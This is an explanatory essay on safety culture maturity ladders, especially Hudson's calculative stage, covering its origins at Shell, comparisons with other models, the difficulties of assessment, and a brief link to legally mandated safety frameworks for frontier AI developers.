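# Safety culture maturity ladders, the calculative stage, and legal mandates on AI developers

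## The ladder from pathological to generative

A safety culture maturity ladder ranks organisations in stages by how they treat danger, with each stage supposed to build on the one before. The best-known version came out of the oil and gas industry at the end of the 1990s and has five stages: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A pathological company worries mainly about getting caught, a calculative company runs safety through procedures, audits and numbers, and a generative company makes safety part of how people do every job. Similar ladders have since spread to construction, shipping and health care, though it is still disputed whether organisations develop in this order.

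### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. *Towards a Mature Safety Culture* (Lardner, Fleming and Joyner, 2001) reports that the plant operators' errors and violations of operating procedures were taken as evidence of a poor safety culture there.

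The group defined safety culture five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. Its two components are the framework of policies, duties and resources that management supplies and the attitude with which staff respond to it. The group thought the framework could exist without the attitude, and warned that "sound procedures and good practices are not fully adequate if merely practised mechanically". It expected every plant manager who read its description to reply that the plant already did all this, so it attached a long set of questions for self-examination and asked readers not to treat them as a yes/no checklist.

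The IAEA (1998) conceded that the concept of safety culture was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised what it meant in practice. Rival definitions also multiplied. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, lists several, ranging from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, a 2025 review by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, found no consensus on how to define safety culture or how best to measure it. Most definitions, though, include the shared values, beliefs and working habits that determine how an organisation treats danger.

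### Westrum's three types

The ladder began with the work of Ron Westrum, a sociologist at Eastern Michigan University, who sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially information that something is wrong. *Getting information flow* (Westrum, 2016), a talk to Canadian transport officials, summarises pathological cultures as centred on power, bureaucratic cultures on "turf" and rules, and generative cultures on the mission.

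The types differ in six ways. The table follows the version Hudson reproduced in *Safety Culture*, a December 1999 workshop paper. "Bridging" means contact between departments.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Hidden | May be ignored | Actively sought |
| Messengers | "Shot" | Tolerated | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Split into compartments | Shared |
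| Bridging | Discouraged | Allowed, but discouraged | Rewarded |
| Failure | Covered up | Met with justice and mercy | Leads to an inquiry |
| New ideas | Crushed | Seen as creating problems | Welcomed |

In organizations in the bureaucratic column, bad news can go unaddressed even though nobody is hiding it. The person who brings it keeps their job and may even get a polite hearing. Westrum gives an example from the American military. In 1992, fighter jets and helicopters had a near-miss over Iraq. The story came out one night in a bar that Army and Air Force personnel shared, but no one phoned to report it because it was unclear whose job that was. In 1994, the same kind of encounter over northern Iraq ended with two Black Hawk helicopters shot down and 26 people dead.

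Westrum's scheme later spread to software. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software organisations, uses a later wording in which the middle type is "rule oriented" and its messengers are "neglected", slightly harsher than the earlier "tolerated".

The table describes three kinds of organisation but does not imply a route from one to another. A pathological company might become generative under a new chief executive without passing through the middle column, and the six contrasts would describe it equally well before and after. Hudson credited Westrum with laying out a "natural and evolutionary progression" of cultures, which is a much stronger claim than a typology and needs its own evidence.

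### Piper Alpha and the management system

The second ingredient was a disaster. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, and 167 men died. Patrick Hudson, a Leiden University researcher who became the ladder's main author, began his career in safety in the aftermath, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. (His own paper of 2001 puts the disaster in 1987, which is a slip.)

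That paper gives an insider's history of what the disaster changed at Shell. Hudson wrote in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* (2001) that, up to the mid-1980s, people in the oil business commonly thought of it as dangerous work in which hard men took risks. Shell then borrowed from the chemical company DuPont and adopted eleven principles, including that leaders should commit to safety and that somebody should investigate accidents. Hudson didn't object to any of the principles, but he complained that they formed an unstructured list and gave managers no guidance on how to act. Audits at the time had a similar weakness. An auditor might check whether a site had as many fire extinguishers as the law required, and learn only indirectly whether it was safe.

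Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, proposed a more systematic approach. The state would set goals and let companies choose how to meet them, provided each company ran a safety management system and could demonstrate in a safety case that the system worked. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular operation is acceptably safe.

A safety management system is a documented cycle of policy, hazard analysis, controls, audit and correction. In Hudson's generic version, leaders first set a policy and objectives, then assign responsibilities and resources. The company analyses its hazards, plans its controls and puts them into practice. It then looks for problems through monitoring, audits and a management review, each of which leads to corrections at an earlier step. The cycle resembles the "plan, do, check" loop of industrial quality control,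 and Cullen had pointed to the general standards for quality management as a model.

The hazard analysis at the centre of Shell's version asked four things:

- What hazards are there in this operation?
- How important is each one?
- How will the company control it?
- What will the company do if control fails?

To answer the first question, Shell kept a register of hazards so that sites could learn from one another. Its entries ranged from gas leaks and building fires to container ships drifting into platforms, military aircraft crashing onto facilities, and attacks by hippopotamuses and grizzly bears. For the second, staff placed each hazard on a grid according to its severity, from no injury to multiple deaths, and its rough frequency, from "never heard of in industry" to several times a year at a single location. They gave the most attention to hazards in the high-risk corner and could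 set aside those that were very unlikely at their site, such as hippopotamus attacks in Norway. Some people at Shell resisted the fourth question, arguing that a company that managed its hazards properly would not need recovery measures, a belief Hudson considered dangerous.

Injury rates in the industry fell after 1989, as these management systems came into use. Hudson wrote that their effect "can be inferred, but not proven" from the injury curve. In one company, a considerable part of the fall in injuries that caused missed workdays had come from moving injured workers onto restricted duties, so that they no longer counted as absent.

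By the late 1990s Shell had its management systems in place and was adding occupational health and environmental protection to them. Hudson asked whether there was another stage beyond this integrated system. He answered that a management system is a rational invention, written in offices and open to objective audit, and that people must also bring to it enthusiasm, care and belief, which an auditor cannot define. In a safety culture people do what they should because they want to, while a managed organisation still needs somebody to check that they do it.

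### Five rungs

Hudson and the psychologist Dianne Parker, working with colleagues at Shell, extended Westrum's typology into a five-stage ladder, with Westrum's cooperation. They added a reactive stage between pathological and bureaucratic, and a proactive stage between bureaucratic and generative. They also renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative" to stress that people at this stage justify safety with quantitative risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses. *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, Goncalves Filho and Waterson's review of 41 publications, gives two practical reasons for the change from three stages to five. It allowed finer distinctions, and it introduced terms that people in the industry already used.

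Each rung has a slogan, which Hudson wrote as the organisation's own voice:

- **Pathological:** when it comes to danger, "who cares as long as we're not caught".
- **Reactive:** safety matters, and "we do a lot every time we have an accident".
- **Calculative:** by now "we have systems in place to manage all hazards".
- **Proactive:** with the systems running, "we work on the problems that we still find".
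- **Generative:** quite simply, "safety is how we do business round here".

The slogans differ in what prompts a company to act. A pathological company acts when an inspector arrives, and a reactive one acts after someone gets hurt. A calculative company acts when its system requires it. A proactive company looks for problems its system has missed and involves the workforce in the search. In a generative company, this habit is so ingrained that it is almost invisible. Hudson equated this top rung with the "high reliability organisations" that researchers at Berkeley had studied. He described its characteristic mood as "chronic unease", meaning that people don't treat a long run without accidents as a reason to relax.

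Informedness and trust are both supposed to rise from the bottom rung to the top. Informedness means that people at every level know what is going on. Trust matters partly because informedness depends on it, since a worker who expects punishment will not report a mistake. Hudson took much of this from the psychologist James Reason, who had described a safety culture as informed, willing to report, just, flexible and able to learn. Hudson also argued that much of the paperwork at the lower stages exists because managers do not trust people to do the work safely, so an organisation that gains trust should be able to drop some of that paperwork. On this account, a very safe company might have less paperwork than a mediocre one, which would make safety harder to judge from documents.

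Hudson held that every organisation past the pathological stage places a high value on safety, and that these organisations differ mainly in their beliefs and working practices. If he is right, a company's sincere declaration that safety comes first shows that it is past the pathological stage, but says little about which later stage it has reached.

Hudson argued that the rungs come in this order because a proactive organisation uses the same kinds of systems as a calculative one, so a company cannot become proactive without first acquiring them. That is plausible, but it shows only that the systems have to be there, not that a company must spend years with a calculative culture first. It leaves open whether a new company could build its procedures and its habits of candour together. Hudson made the claim cautiously, writing that the order "appears logical, at least" and that the leap from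 pathological straight to calculative is "probably" impossible. He also said that his experience came from oil and gas and, more recently, commercial aviation. The ladder strongly resembles Shell's own history as he told it, from hard men taking risks, through lists of principles and then management systems, to a culture still to come. Shell's path may be typical, but one company's history cannot establish that.

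Hudson described all five stages in detail in his paper for the Siena workshop of 1–2 December 1999, though the model is often dated slightly too late. Curti and colleagues place the five levels in 2001, and Goncalves Filho and Waterson also cite a 2001 paper for them. The printed Siena paper cites conference papers from 2000, so Hudson may have revised it after the meeting.

### Rule-following on other ladders

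Hudson's ladder is one of several maturity models. The idea of ranking organisations by maturity came from quality management, where in 1979 Philip Crosby proposed a five-stage grid running from "uncertainty" to "certainty". The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the grid to judge how well organisations build software. According to Goncalves Filho and Waterson, the format then spread through industry.

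The two most important safety ladders to compare with Hudson's are DuPont's Bradley curve and Mark Fleming's model. DuPont developed the Bradley curve in 1995, and many people consider it the first safety culture maturity model. Fleming developed his model in a project that the UK's Health and Safety Executive and the oil industry jointly funded, and he took its format from the software model. Both ladders have a rung for organisations that equate safety with following rules, but neither puts it where Hudson does.

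| Ladder | Rungs, lowest to highest | Rung where rules and procedures dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson | Pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive, generative | Calculative: third of five |
| Bradley curve | Reactive, dependent, independent, interdependent | Dependent: second of four |
| Fleming | Emerging, managing, involving, cooperating, continually improving | Managing: second of five |

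In the "dependent" stage of the Bradley curve, supervisors control the work and safety depends mostly on written rules. At Fleming's "managing" level, the company works to prevent accidents but, in Curti and colleagues' summary, defines safety only as following rules and procedures. So a company that does only what its manual requires is halfway up one ladder and near the bottom of another. The calculative stage counts as the middle partly because of how many levels its designers put below it.

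Fleming's ladder also starts at a more advanced stage than Hudson's. Lardner and colleagues, including Fleming, restrict it to organisations that already have an adequate safety management system, obey health and safety law, and no longer have most of their accidents because of technical failures. RSSB's *Safety Culture ToolKit* accordingly describes organisations at even the lowest level as focusing on technical and procedural solutions and on compliance with regulations. Hudson's ladder treats legal compliance as something a company achieves on the way up, while Fleming's requires it from the start. The ladders still place a focus on rules and procedures below the top level.

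The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because new laws require them to write, publish and follow safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it will then do. The frameworks look much like the systems and procedures of Hudson's middle rung. Hudson thought that regulators help an organisation reach that rung but then tend to hinder the next step, so the same law could help one developer advance and hold another back.

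## The calculative stage from the inside

Hudson meant the word "calculative" literally. Managers at this stage estimate how likely an accident is and what it would cost, then compare that with the cost of preventing it.

In a hypothetical example, engineers expect a pump seal to fail once in 50 years, at a cost of £5 million, so the expected loss is £100,000 a year. A gas detector that would halve that loss saves £50,000 a year and costs £30,000 a year, so the company buys it. After several years without a failure, the engineers revise their estimate to one failure in 100 years, although the pump hasn't changed. The detector now saves £25,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

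Hudson thought that simple calculations of this kind often favour safety, because accidents cost money and a reputation for carelessness costs more. A company can build an impressive safety record on them. He still called safety at this stage "an add-on, certainly when seen from outside", and in his 2001 paper he described the stage as the "mechanical application of a management system". For organisations at or below this stage, he wanted "safety culture" to refer only to formal and superficial structures.

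Organisations above the calculative stage also calculate, so calculation alone can't distinguish it. Hudson's list of the features of a true safety culture includes risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and the belief that safety makes commercial sense, and his main argument to managers for moving up the ladder is that it pays. The difference seems to be that calculative managers need the calculations as a reason to act at all, while people at higher stages already think safety is worthwhile in its own right and use the calculations to choose between measures.

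### The middle column of the table

The 1999 paper describes each rung under five headings drawn up for oil and gas companies. The three middle rungs are summarized below.

| | Reactive | Calculative | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Managers demand figures on failures; nobody understands the statistics; safety is a hot topic after an accident | Many graphs and statistics, no follow-up; little feedback to workers; staff read procedures once | Managers go and look for themselves; workers ask for safety topics in ordinary meetings |
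| Attitudes | Individuals cause failures; workers need educating | Workers take more part, with little effect; they see managers as obsessed with safety without meaning it | Managers promote involvement, but supervisors organise it and obsess over statistics |
| Safety department | Meets legal requirements; rewrites procedures after accidents | Well accepted; prefers standard procedures off the shelf; many procedures, few checks on their use | Joins in early design; workers rewrite procedures; people complain about targets set from outside |
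| Organisational behaviour | Managers hold workers responsible and overreact | People play with numbers and believe the company is doing well despite contrary signs; nobody challenges targets | Managers know the risks, walk the site and study near misses |
| Working behaviour | Basic legal requirements met; the site gets tidier when an inspection is due | Clean and tidy site, with prizes for housekeeping | Time and money for improvements before anyone gets hurt |

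Statistics without follow-up are also listed under the reactive stage, so they don't distinguish it from the calculative stage. The difference is that reactive managers ask for figures because something has gone wrong, while a calculative company has an accepted department that produces graphs as part of its normal work. *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index* (2022), which summarises the ladder for process industries, describes calculative-stage data as imposed by management and not sought by the workforce. Reports of failures go up the hierarchy, but very little information comes back down. Even when managers learn of a problem, action is slow.

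Procedures multiply for a similar reason. A reactive company rewrites a procedure to prevent a repeat of the accident it has just had. A calculative company tries to cover problems it hasn't yet solved, and it prefers ready-made standard procedures, so the people who do the job may not have helped write them. Few people check whether anyone knows or uses these procedures. Generative companies have few procedures, and workers write them.

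Complaints about targets appear on the higher rung because people who complain about a target have usually asked whether it measures anything useful, which nobody does at a calculative company.

Hudson sums up calculative management as one that "cares but not always knows", while reactive management knows but does not always care. Managers on the middle rung therefore mostly lack information. They also find it hard to admit that a solution may not work the first time. The people at Shell who saw no need to plan for failed controls had the same difficulty, and Hudson later took their view as a sign of a calculative culture at best. Hospital research gives some independent support for his worry. *Achieving and Maintaining Safety in Healthcare Requires Unwavering Institutional and Individual Commitments* (2021) reports that hospitals with high death rates were no worse than those with low ones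 at preventing complications after surgery, but were worse at rescuing patients once a complication had begun.

### One permit on five rungs

On many industrial sites, a hazardous job needs a work permit, a form that lists the precautions and that a responsible person signs before work starts. In this constructed example, a crew is about to open a pump. The supervisor has signed the line on the permit confirming that the valve feeding the pump is isolated, meaning shut and locked so that nothing can flow. But the supervisor didn't go to look, and the valve is open. A fitter on her way to another job happens to notice that the valve has no lock and shouts to the crew to stop before anyone gets hurt.

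The Energy Institute, which publishes a toolkit for improving safety culture, points out that most barriers between a hazard and an accident are just people following systems and rules. A permit is one such barrier, and it protects the crew only if what the signer confirmed is true.

At a pathological company, when a fitter tells her supervisor that a valve is open, the supervisor tells her to mind her own job. Somebody shuts the valve. The company files the signed permit because the law requires one, and that permit is the only record of the morning. The fitter learns not to report such problems, and nothing else changes.

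At a reactive company, the site manager hears about it by word of mouth before lunch is over and is furious for a day. The supervisor gets a warning in his personnel file, and everyone else gets a reminder to follow the permit procedure. If gas had escaped and burned someone, the company would have investigated, retrained the shift and rewritten the procedure. Instead, people forget the matter within a week.

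The calculative company does much more. The fitter fills in a near-miss card, as she was trained to. A safety adviser enters it in the incident database under "permit not followed", where it is the seventh such event of the quarter. The target is fewer than ten, so the bar on the monthly graph stays green. The safety committee asks for a corrective action anyway, and the adviser adds a second signature line to the permit form. Six months later an auditor pulls fifty permits, finds both signatures on every one and closes the action. Nobody has told the fitter what happened to her card or asked the supervisor why he signed. He had eleven permits to issue before seven in the morning, and the valve was a ten-minute walk away. The second signatory, who sits at the next desk, signs for the same reasons.

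At a proactive company, a manager walks out to the valve with the fitter and the supervisor and asks how the morning went. She hears about the eleven permits, and two other supervisors admit that they do the same on busy days. She records why it happened as well as what happened. The company spreads the jobs over the day, the people who use the form rewrite it, and crews test the isolation themselves before they open anything. A month later the manager checks valves instead of permits. But she is still the one pushing for these changes, and without her it might have ended with the card.

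The case is hard to imagine at a generative company, where the crew would normally have tested the valve whatever the form said. Suppose this crew also failed to test it. The supervisor reports that same morning that he signed the form, and crews at other sites hear about it within the week. People are bothered most by having found out by luck. They ask which other signatures nobody checks, and they stop requiring a few that never protected anyone. The record may be only a short message and a changed routine.

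At the calculative company, every part of the system worked as designed, yet the next crew is in as much danger as the last. An outsider who saw only the files would find a card, a database entry, a graph, a corrective action and a clean audit at the calculative company, and rather less at the generative one. Because this case is invented, it can't show that real companies fit the stages this neatly. A plant could handle permits like a proactive company and chemical exposure like a reactive one.

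### Having a system and using it

The company in the example did at least use its reporting system, and Hudson, in *Moving up the Culture Ladder*, a later talk, treated that as the mark of the stage. He had noticed that companies placed themselves higher than he would have, and that when he challenged them they answered that they had this or that "in place". He came to separate four conditions, one for each step up the ladder:

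- **In place:** the system exists. Getting this far takes a company from pathological to reactive.
- **In operation:** people use it, which makes the company calculative.
- **Effective:** it changes what people do, which makes the company proactive.
- **Permanent:** nobody imagines working any other way, which makes it generative.

In one of his examples, a national aviation regulator set up an accident investigation bureau, which then created a confidential reporting system for the industry. The system received two reports in its first year and passed its audit.

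This doesn't quite fit the 1999 table, in which calculative staff read a procedure once and few people check whether it is used. A company with a shelf of unread procedures is calculative according to the table but reactive according to the talk. The later version is more demanding and probably more useful, since an observer can find out whether people use a system more easily than what they believe about it. Under it, a legal mandate that only gets documents written would leave a company on the reactive rung.

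Moving a system from operation to effectiveness is hard. With an incident database, managers must first get people to enter incidents, then train them to know what is worth reporting and how to investigate it. Even then, the database may only produce numbers for a quarterly report. Hudson counted a database as effective only if its contents could surprise managers and help them decide where to spend money, rather than justify decisions they had already made. He mentioned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where about 110 people submitted an average of over 100 cards a day, "not that it helped". The example shows that a disaster can happen even where a system is heavily used, but a single rig chosen after its disaster can't show whether rigs with fewer cards fared better.

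He thought companies already knew how to do this properly because they do it with money. For example, a new manager does not change how people claim expenses.

### A real gain over the rungs below

The calculative company is the only one of the three lower companies with a record that anybody could use later, though the worked example makes it sound somewhat foolish. A new manager who finds seven cards about permits in one quarter can start asking questions, whereas her counterpart at the pathological company has a file of permits that all look fine. This is the sense in which Hudson called technical steps and procedures "necessary but not sufficient" for a safety culture.

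The calculative stage is also hard to reach. In his talk, Hudson called getting out of the pathological stage "the hardest change of all". He thought reactive companies already have good attitudes but lack the managerial skill to act on them, so senior managers must keep themselves and everyone else using the systems until doing so becomes normal. Many organisations have managed this, and he said it shows in their performance.

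Shell's experience supports this. In *Hearts and Minds Programmes the Road Map to Improved HSE Culture*, Holstvoogd, van der Graaf and colleagues (2006) credited the company's past safety improvement to technology and management systems. They were mostly Shell staff, writing with Hudson to introduce a programme aimed at behaviour and culture, so they had little reason to exaggerate what the older methods had achieved. They may still have given the systems slightly too much credit. Before 1985 Shell's injury rate was no better than the industry average, and Hudson linked its improvement in 1986 to the eleven safety principles, which Shell adopted before it had the later kind of management system.

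A company may also need less from the calculative stage than it tends to produce. Staff in Shell's British business expected that a safety case would need to be massively detailed to satisfy the authorities. The corporate centre wanted something structured and brief, and eventually got its way. Hudson concluded that a good safety case is "actually quite small", because a mass of detail can hide gaps and unwarranted assumptions. He recalled that people were at first tempted to specify and control everything, which gave management systems a reputation for being complicated and expensive.

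### Whether a company can skip the stage

Hudson felt that the calculative stage "can not be circumvented" because a proactive organisation relies on calculative systems. This means a proactive culture needs those systems, but not that it must develop them before its other parts.

Systems are part of a mature safety culture, as grammar is part of fluent speech. Adults often learn grammar from a book and become fluent later, but children pick up both together. A company at the calculative stage has the systems but lacks the shared belief. Other companies may need the same systems without ever having to go through a stage where the belief is missing.

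An order in time requires a further premise, which Hudson supplies elsewhere in the same paper: when a company creates new procedures, "individual beliefs generally lag behind corporate intentions". If belief always comes after the systems, every company will spend some time with the systems but without the belief. This argument is much better, but it depends on a claim about how people behave, which needs evidence, and "generally" allows exceptions. The claim also leaves open how long the lag lasts, and a lag of six weeks would hardly count as a stage.

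Shell found it difficult to describe an existing business in a management system, because people had to examine what they took for granted. Hudson reports that this was easier in Shell's new ventures, where the company defined the safety management system first and used it to run the other business processes, and that this approach made operations safer and saved money. So an operation can start with working systems without first going through a reactive period. Hudson does not say whether people in these ventures also started with proactive habits, and they may have inherited some of Shell's culture.

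The four conditions from his talk impose a stricter order, but only on a single system. A reporting system, for example, has to exist before anyone can use it, and people have to use it before it can be effective. One system might pass from one condition to the next in a few weeks, and a company has many systems. SAFTENG's *Safety Culture Maturity model* explains that an organisation on Fleming's ladder will probably be at different levels on each of ten elements, and that its overall level is roughly their average. Suppose that all ten start at level two and each jumps straight to level four, one after another. When five have jumped, the average is three, so the company passes through the middle level even though none of its elements ever does.

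The component argument does not work for the reactive rung either, because a calculative company does not need to keep the practice of acting only after accidents.

In 2001 Hudson added the words "if only because" to his hedge that the order "appears logical", as though there were other reasons, but he gave none. Later guidance is firmer. Briefing note 9, a guide to safety culture for oil and gas companies, says that skipping levels is "difficult or impossible". RSSB tells rail companies that organisations progress through the levels in sequence and that jumping one is "not advisable", which implies that it is possible. RSSB is also describing a ladder of the Fleming type, whose middle rung is "involving", so the rule is now used without the particular argument that Hudson gave for it.

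In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) made the weaker claim that a safety culture develops slowly, shaped by an organisation's circumstances, history, leaders and workers' morale. That could happen along many different routes. Testing whether organisations can skip the calculative stage would mean following many of them for years and looking for any that became proactive without it. Neither of Hudson's papers reports anything like this, so the claim that the stage can't be skipped is best read as an informed guess about large industrial companies.

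### Why companies stay, and why they slip back

According to Hudson, reactive organisations think that nothing better exists and that anyone who claims better results is probably lying. Calculative organisations know that they could improve, but they stay where they are because they are comfortable. The systems run, the auditors are content, and to go further, managers who worked hard to get there would have to take apart something that seems to be working. A colleague of Hudson's compared it to changing one's grip on a golf club, which hurts at first while the old grip still feels right. If the workforce resists, committed managers may still carry the change through. If the managers themselves resist, he saw little hope, because they will force even the most willing workers back to the old way.

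The generative stage is also hard to describe. Calculative organisations are all much alike, whatever work they do, so a company that wants to become one can copy another's manuals and committees. A generative organisation takes its structure from its own tasks, so each differs a little from the next and none makes a good template. Hudson compared the calculative company to a caterpillar that admires a butterfly but can find nothing on its own body that looks like a wing. To make the change, head office has to return the knowledge it has spent years collecting to the people on site, who need new training to use it. Managers must also give up some control, and many fear what workers will do with the freedom.

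Apart from comfort, a company might stay at the calculative stage because moving up a rung isn't worth the money, which is the kind of conclusion a calculative manager would trust. Hudson denied this, arguing that the most safety-minded companies are also among the most profitable. But the causation could run the other way, since profitable companies can better afford safety, and the work he cited for the size of the benefit was one he co-wrote.

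Hopkins disputes Hudson's view of what the calculative company lacks. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he argues that oil and gas companies won't become highly reliable through campaigns to change hearts and minds on the front line. They should identify the obvious precursors to catastrophe and work seriously to eliminate them, with firm leadership from the top. In the permit case, senior managers would treat a valve left open despite a signed form as a warning of an explosion, and pursue the problem until it stopped recurring. Hudson also wants committed leaders, so their views are closer than Hopkins's title suggests. They disagree about whether the whole workforce's beliefs have to change before the danger falls.

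Companies that do start to climb often slip back, and Hudson thought the usual cause was success. Injuries fall, managers "take their eyes off the ball", and they cut the effort because the problem looks solved. Paying attention only while there are accidents is reactive behaviour, so the company may drop below the rung it started from. It is the same mistake to calculate, after some quiet years, that the gas detector no longer pays for itself. The 2021 health-care review describes a similar pattern in hospitals, where checklists reduced bloodstream infections from catheters and then brought a risk of complacency.

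Failure can have the same effect, because managers under pressure go back to whatever worked before. So can the departure of the one senior person pushing for change. Hudson describes a very advanced Australian coal mine whose new foreign owner ordered it to replace its processes with the owner's, which had produced worse results elsewhere. The miners quietly carried on as before. The Nut Island sewage works in Massachusetts did so well that it lost senior management's attention, and it went from being the best to pumping raw sewage into the sea off Boston.

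Hudson also expected large organisations to become heavily bureaucratic unless they actively resisted it, and thought small ones much more likely to get past the calculative stage. He counted regulators as a further, external barrier.

People inside a company may not notice that it is slipping, because they still value safety as much as before while beliefs and working practices deteriorate. Managers can then defend each cut by pointing to values they sincerely hold, a defence Hudson called "specious".

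## How an organisation is placed on a rung, and how far to trust the result

Companies and outside observers such as Hudson can disagree about which rung a company is on. The usual way to settle this is to give people a grid of short descriptions, one for each rung, and ask them to pick those that sound most like their own workplace.

### Writing the descriptions

Parker, Lawrie and Hudson built the grid for the five-stage ladder in an interview study published in 2006. They used the safety literature to list 18 aspects of a company, some concrete, such as audits and contractor management, and others less tangible, such as how safety meetings feel. They asked 26 senior oil and gas executives to describe how each aspect would look at each stage. The grid has a row for each aspect, a column for each stage and a few lines of text, based on the executives' answers, in each of its 90 cells.

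Oil industry employees could relate the descriptions to their own experience of work. Researchers call this face validity, meaning that a tool appears to informed people to measure what it should. It is a reasonable first check, and it helps that the wording came from people who had run such companies.

But the interviewers supplied the five levels and the executives described each one, so their answers could not have shown that there are only three levels, or that companies don't fall into levels at all. The executives also described what they would expect to see, so one who had never been inside a generative company could still say what it ought to look like.

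### Placing one company

The matrix became part of Shell's Hearts and Minds programme. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, used it on a service company whose fieldworkers worked on customers' premises, sometimes with radioactive sources. In a meeting of about an hour and a half, eight members of the management team each filled in the matrix alone, then discussed the items on which they had differed most. Two groups of employees, one of three people and one of ten, also filled it in.

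With the rungs numbered from one to five, the managers scored 3.30 and the two employee groups scored 2.23 and 2.34, about one rung lower. The table shows the ticks for two of the 15 topics and for all 15 combined. People who could not choose between two descriptions ticked both, so there are more ticks than people.

| | Pathological | Reactive | Calculative | Proactive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
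| Communicating safety issues: managers | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Communicating safety issues: workforce | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Balance of profit and safety: managers | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Balance of profit and safety: workforce | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All 15 topics, everyone | 18 | 78 | 78 | 44 | 7 |

On both topics, the managers' most common answer was proactive, two rungs above the workforce's most common answer, reactive. An assessment based only on the managers' answers would have given a more favourable picture of the company.

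Somebody then has to turn the ticks into a level, and there is no standard rule for it. Curti and colleagues list several that recent studies have used. Some researchers average the answers and assign a level to each range of averages, some take the level that people chose most often, and some read the evidence and judge which description fits best. Guldenmund's figures show how much depends on the choice:

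- The average of all 225 ticks is 2.75, which rounds to calculative.
- The most popular level is a tie between reactive and calculative, with 78 ticks each.
- Guldenmund's own judgement was that the company was primarily reactive.

His judgement looks right, but he based it on more than the ticks. He had learned from interviews and discussions that the company investigated incidents only when a customer or the government demanded it, and that managers hardly ever visited the places where people worked. The company also had no safety management system, which by Hudson's definition rules out the calculative stage, whatever the average.

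A questionnaire in the same company gave more favourable results. About 39% of employees (187 people) returned it. On a five-point scale, they rated the workforce at 3.52 for working in a safety-conscious way and 2.76 for breaking rules, where lower is better. Guldenmund explained that the two tools cover different things. The matrix is largely about whether the company runs a safety management system, while the questionnaire is about how people see their managers, supervisors and colleagues. This company recruited and trained responsible people and then left them to manage their own work, so it did well on the questionnaire and badly on the matrix. He also asked the employee groups to imagine that the company had just won an award and say what it was for. They suggested round-the-clock availability, satisfied customers, large contracts and the national lottery, but nobody mentioned safety.

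Others have run into the same gap between forms and conversations. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a 2010 assessment at the Norwegian rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results, and concludes that questionnaires alone are not enough. The US National Academies found no agreed best method either, and recommended that companies combine several, with both numbers and qualitative evidence. Some companies do. When the risk consultancy DNV GL assessed its own culture, it used a company-wide survey, accident and incident data, one-to-one interviews and a review of its management system, according to Perry (2016), in *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?*

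Combining methods gives a fuller picture of one company but doesn't make two companies comparable. Two of the studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed used Hudson's model. One, in the Iranian drilling industry, covered four aspects: leadership, participation, communication and learning. The other, at an Indonesian oil and gas company, covered 20, including work permits and contractor management. The same company could be calculative on the first list and reactive on the second at the same time. *Safety culture maturity measurement methods* (Ayob, Che Hassan and Hamid, 2022) found across 29 articles that each industry built or adapted its own method.

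### Two sites with the same average

Suppose an assessor scores two sites on ten aspects, from 1 (pathological) to 5 (generative). Site A gets 3 on all ten. Site B gets 5 on half of them and 1 on the other half.

Site A: (10 × 3) ÷ 10 = 3.0

Site B: (5 × 5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 10 = 3.0

An averaging rule rates both sites as calculative. That describes site A fairly, but the label would mislead anyone who relied on it for site B, where no aspect is calculative. If site B's five low scores include incident reporting and contractor management, the site is hiding its failures even though its training is excellent.

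The spread of the scores would distinguish site B from site A, since site B's scores are each two points from the average and site A's all equal it. A company that reports only a single level omits this information. Reporting the lowest score alongside the average would help, especially for severe accidents, where one neglected aspect may be enough to cause a disaster. BP's Texas City refinery was uneven in this way. An explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005, and a panel chaired by James Baker later found that BP had emphasised personal safety, such as preventing falls, but not process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control.

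A more basic problem is that averaging assumes the rungs are evenly spaced, which nobody has shown. It treats the step from pathological to reactive as being as large as the step from proactive to generative, but Hudson thought the first of these steps was the hardest, which suggests they aren't equal. Guldenmund also warned that his matrix scores were ordinal and did not support numerical inferences.

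The spacing can change which site scores higher. If the assessor numbers the same five rungs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to reflect a large first step, site A averages 4.0 and site B 3.5. If the large step is at the top instead, with rungs numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, site A averages 3.0 and site B 4.0. All three sets of numbers keep the rungs in the same order, and the matrix gives no reason to prefer one of them.

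### Whether employees see five levels

The research team that developed the matrix tested it in *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006). They split the descriptions into single statements, mixed these in a questionnaire and asked employees about their own organisation. They then ran a principal components analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If the calculative stage is a real pattern, an employee who recognises one calculative statement in her company should tend to recognise the others too, and the reactive statements should form a separate group.

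The results partly supported the ladder. The statements within each level were generally consistent with one another, but the five levels were only partly distinct. Employees also tended to group desirable features together and undesirable features together.

A ladder would produce that last pattern, but it would also appear if employees simply agreed with whichever statements matched their overall opinion of the company. The statements would then form two groups, good and bad, with no distinct group in the middle. The calculative stage has both good and bad features, so it most needs evidence of its own. The study also measured perceptions at only one time, so it could not show that companies pass through the levels in order. Hudson and colleagues themselves asked for more research on whether the framework was appropriate and had a sound theoretical basis.

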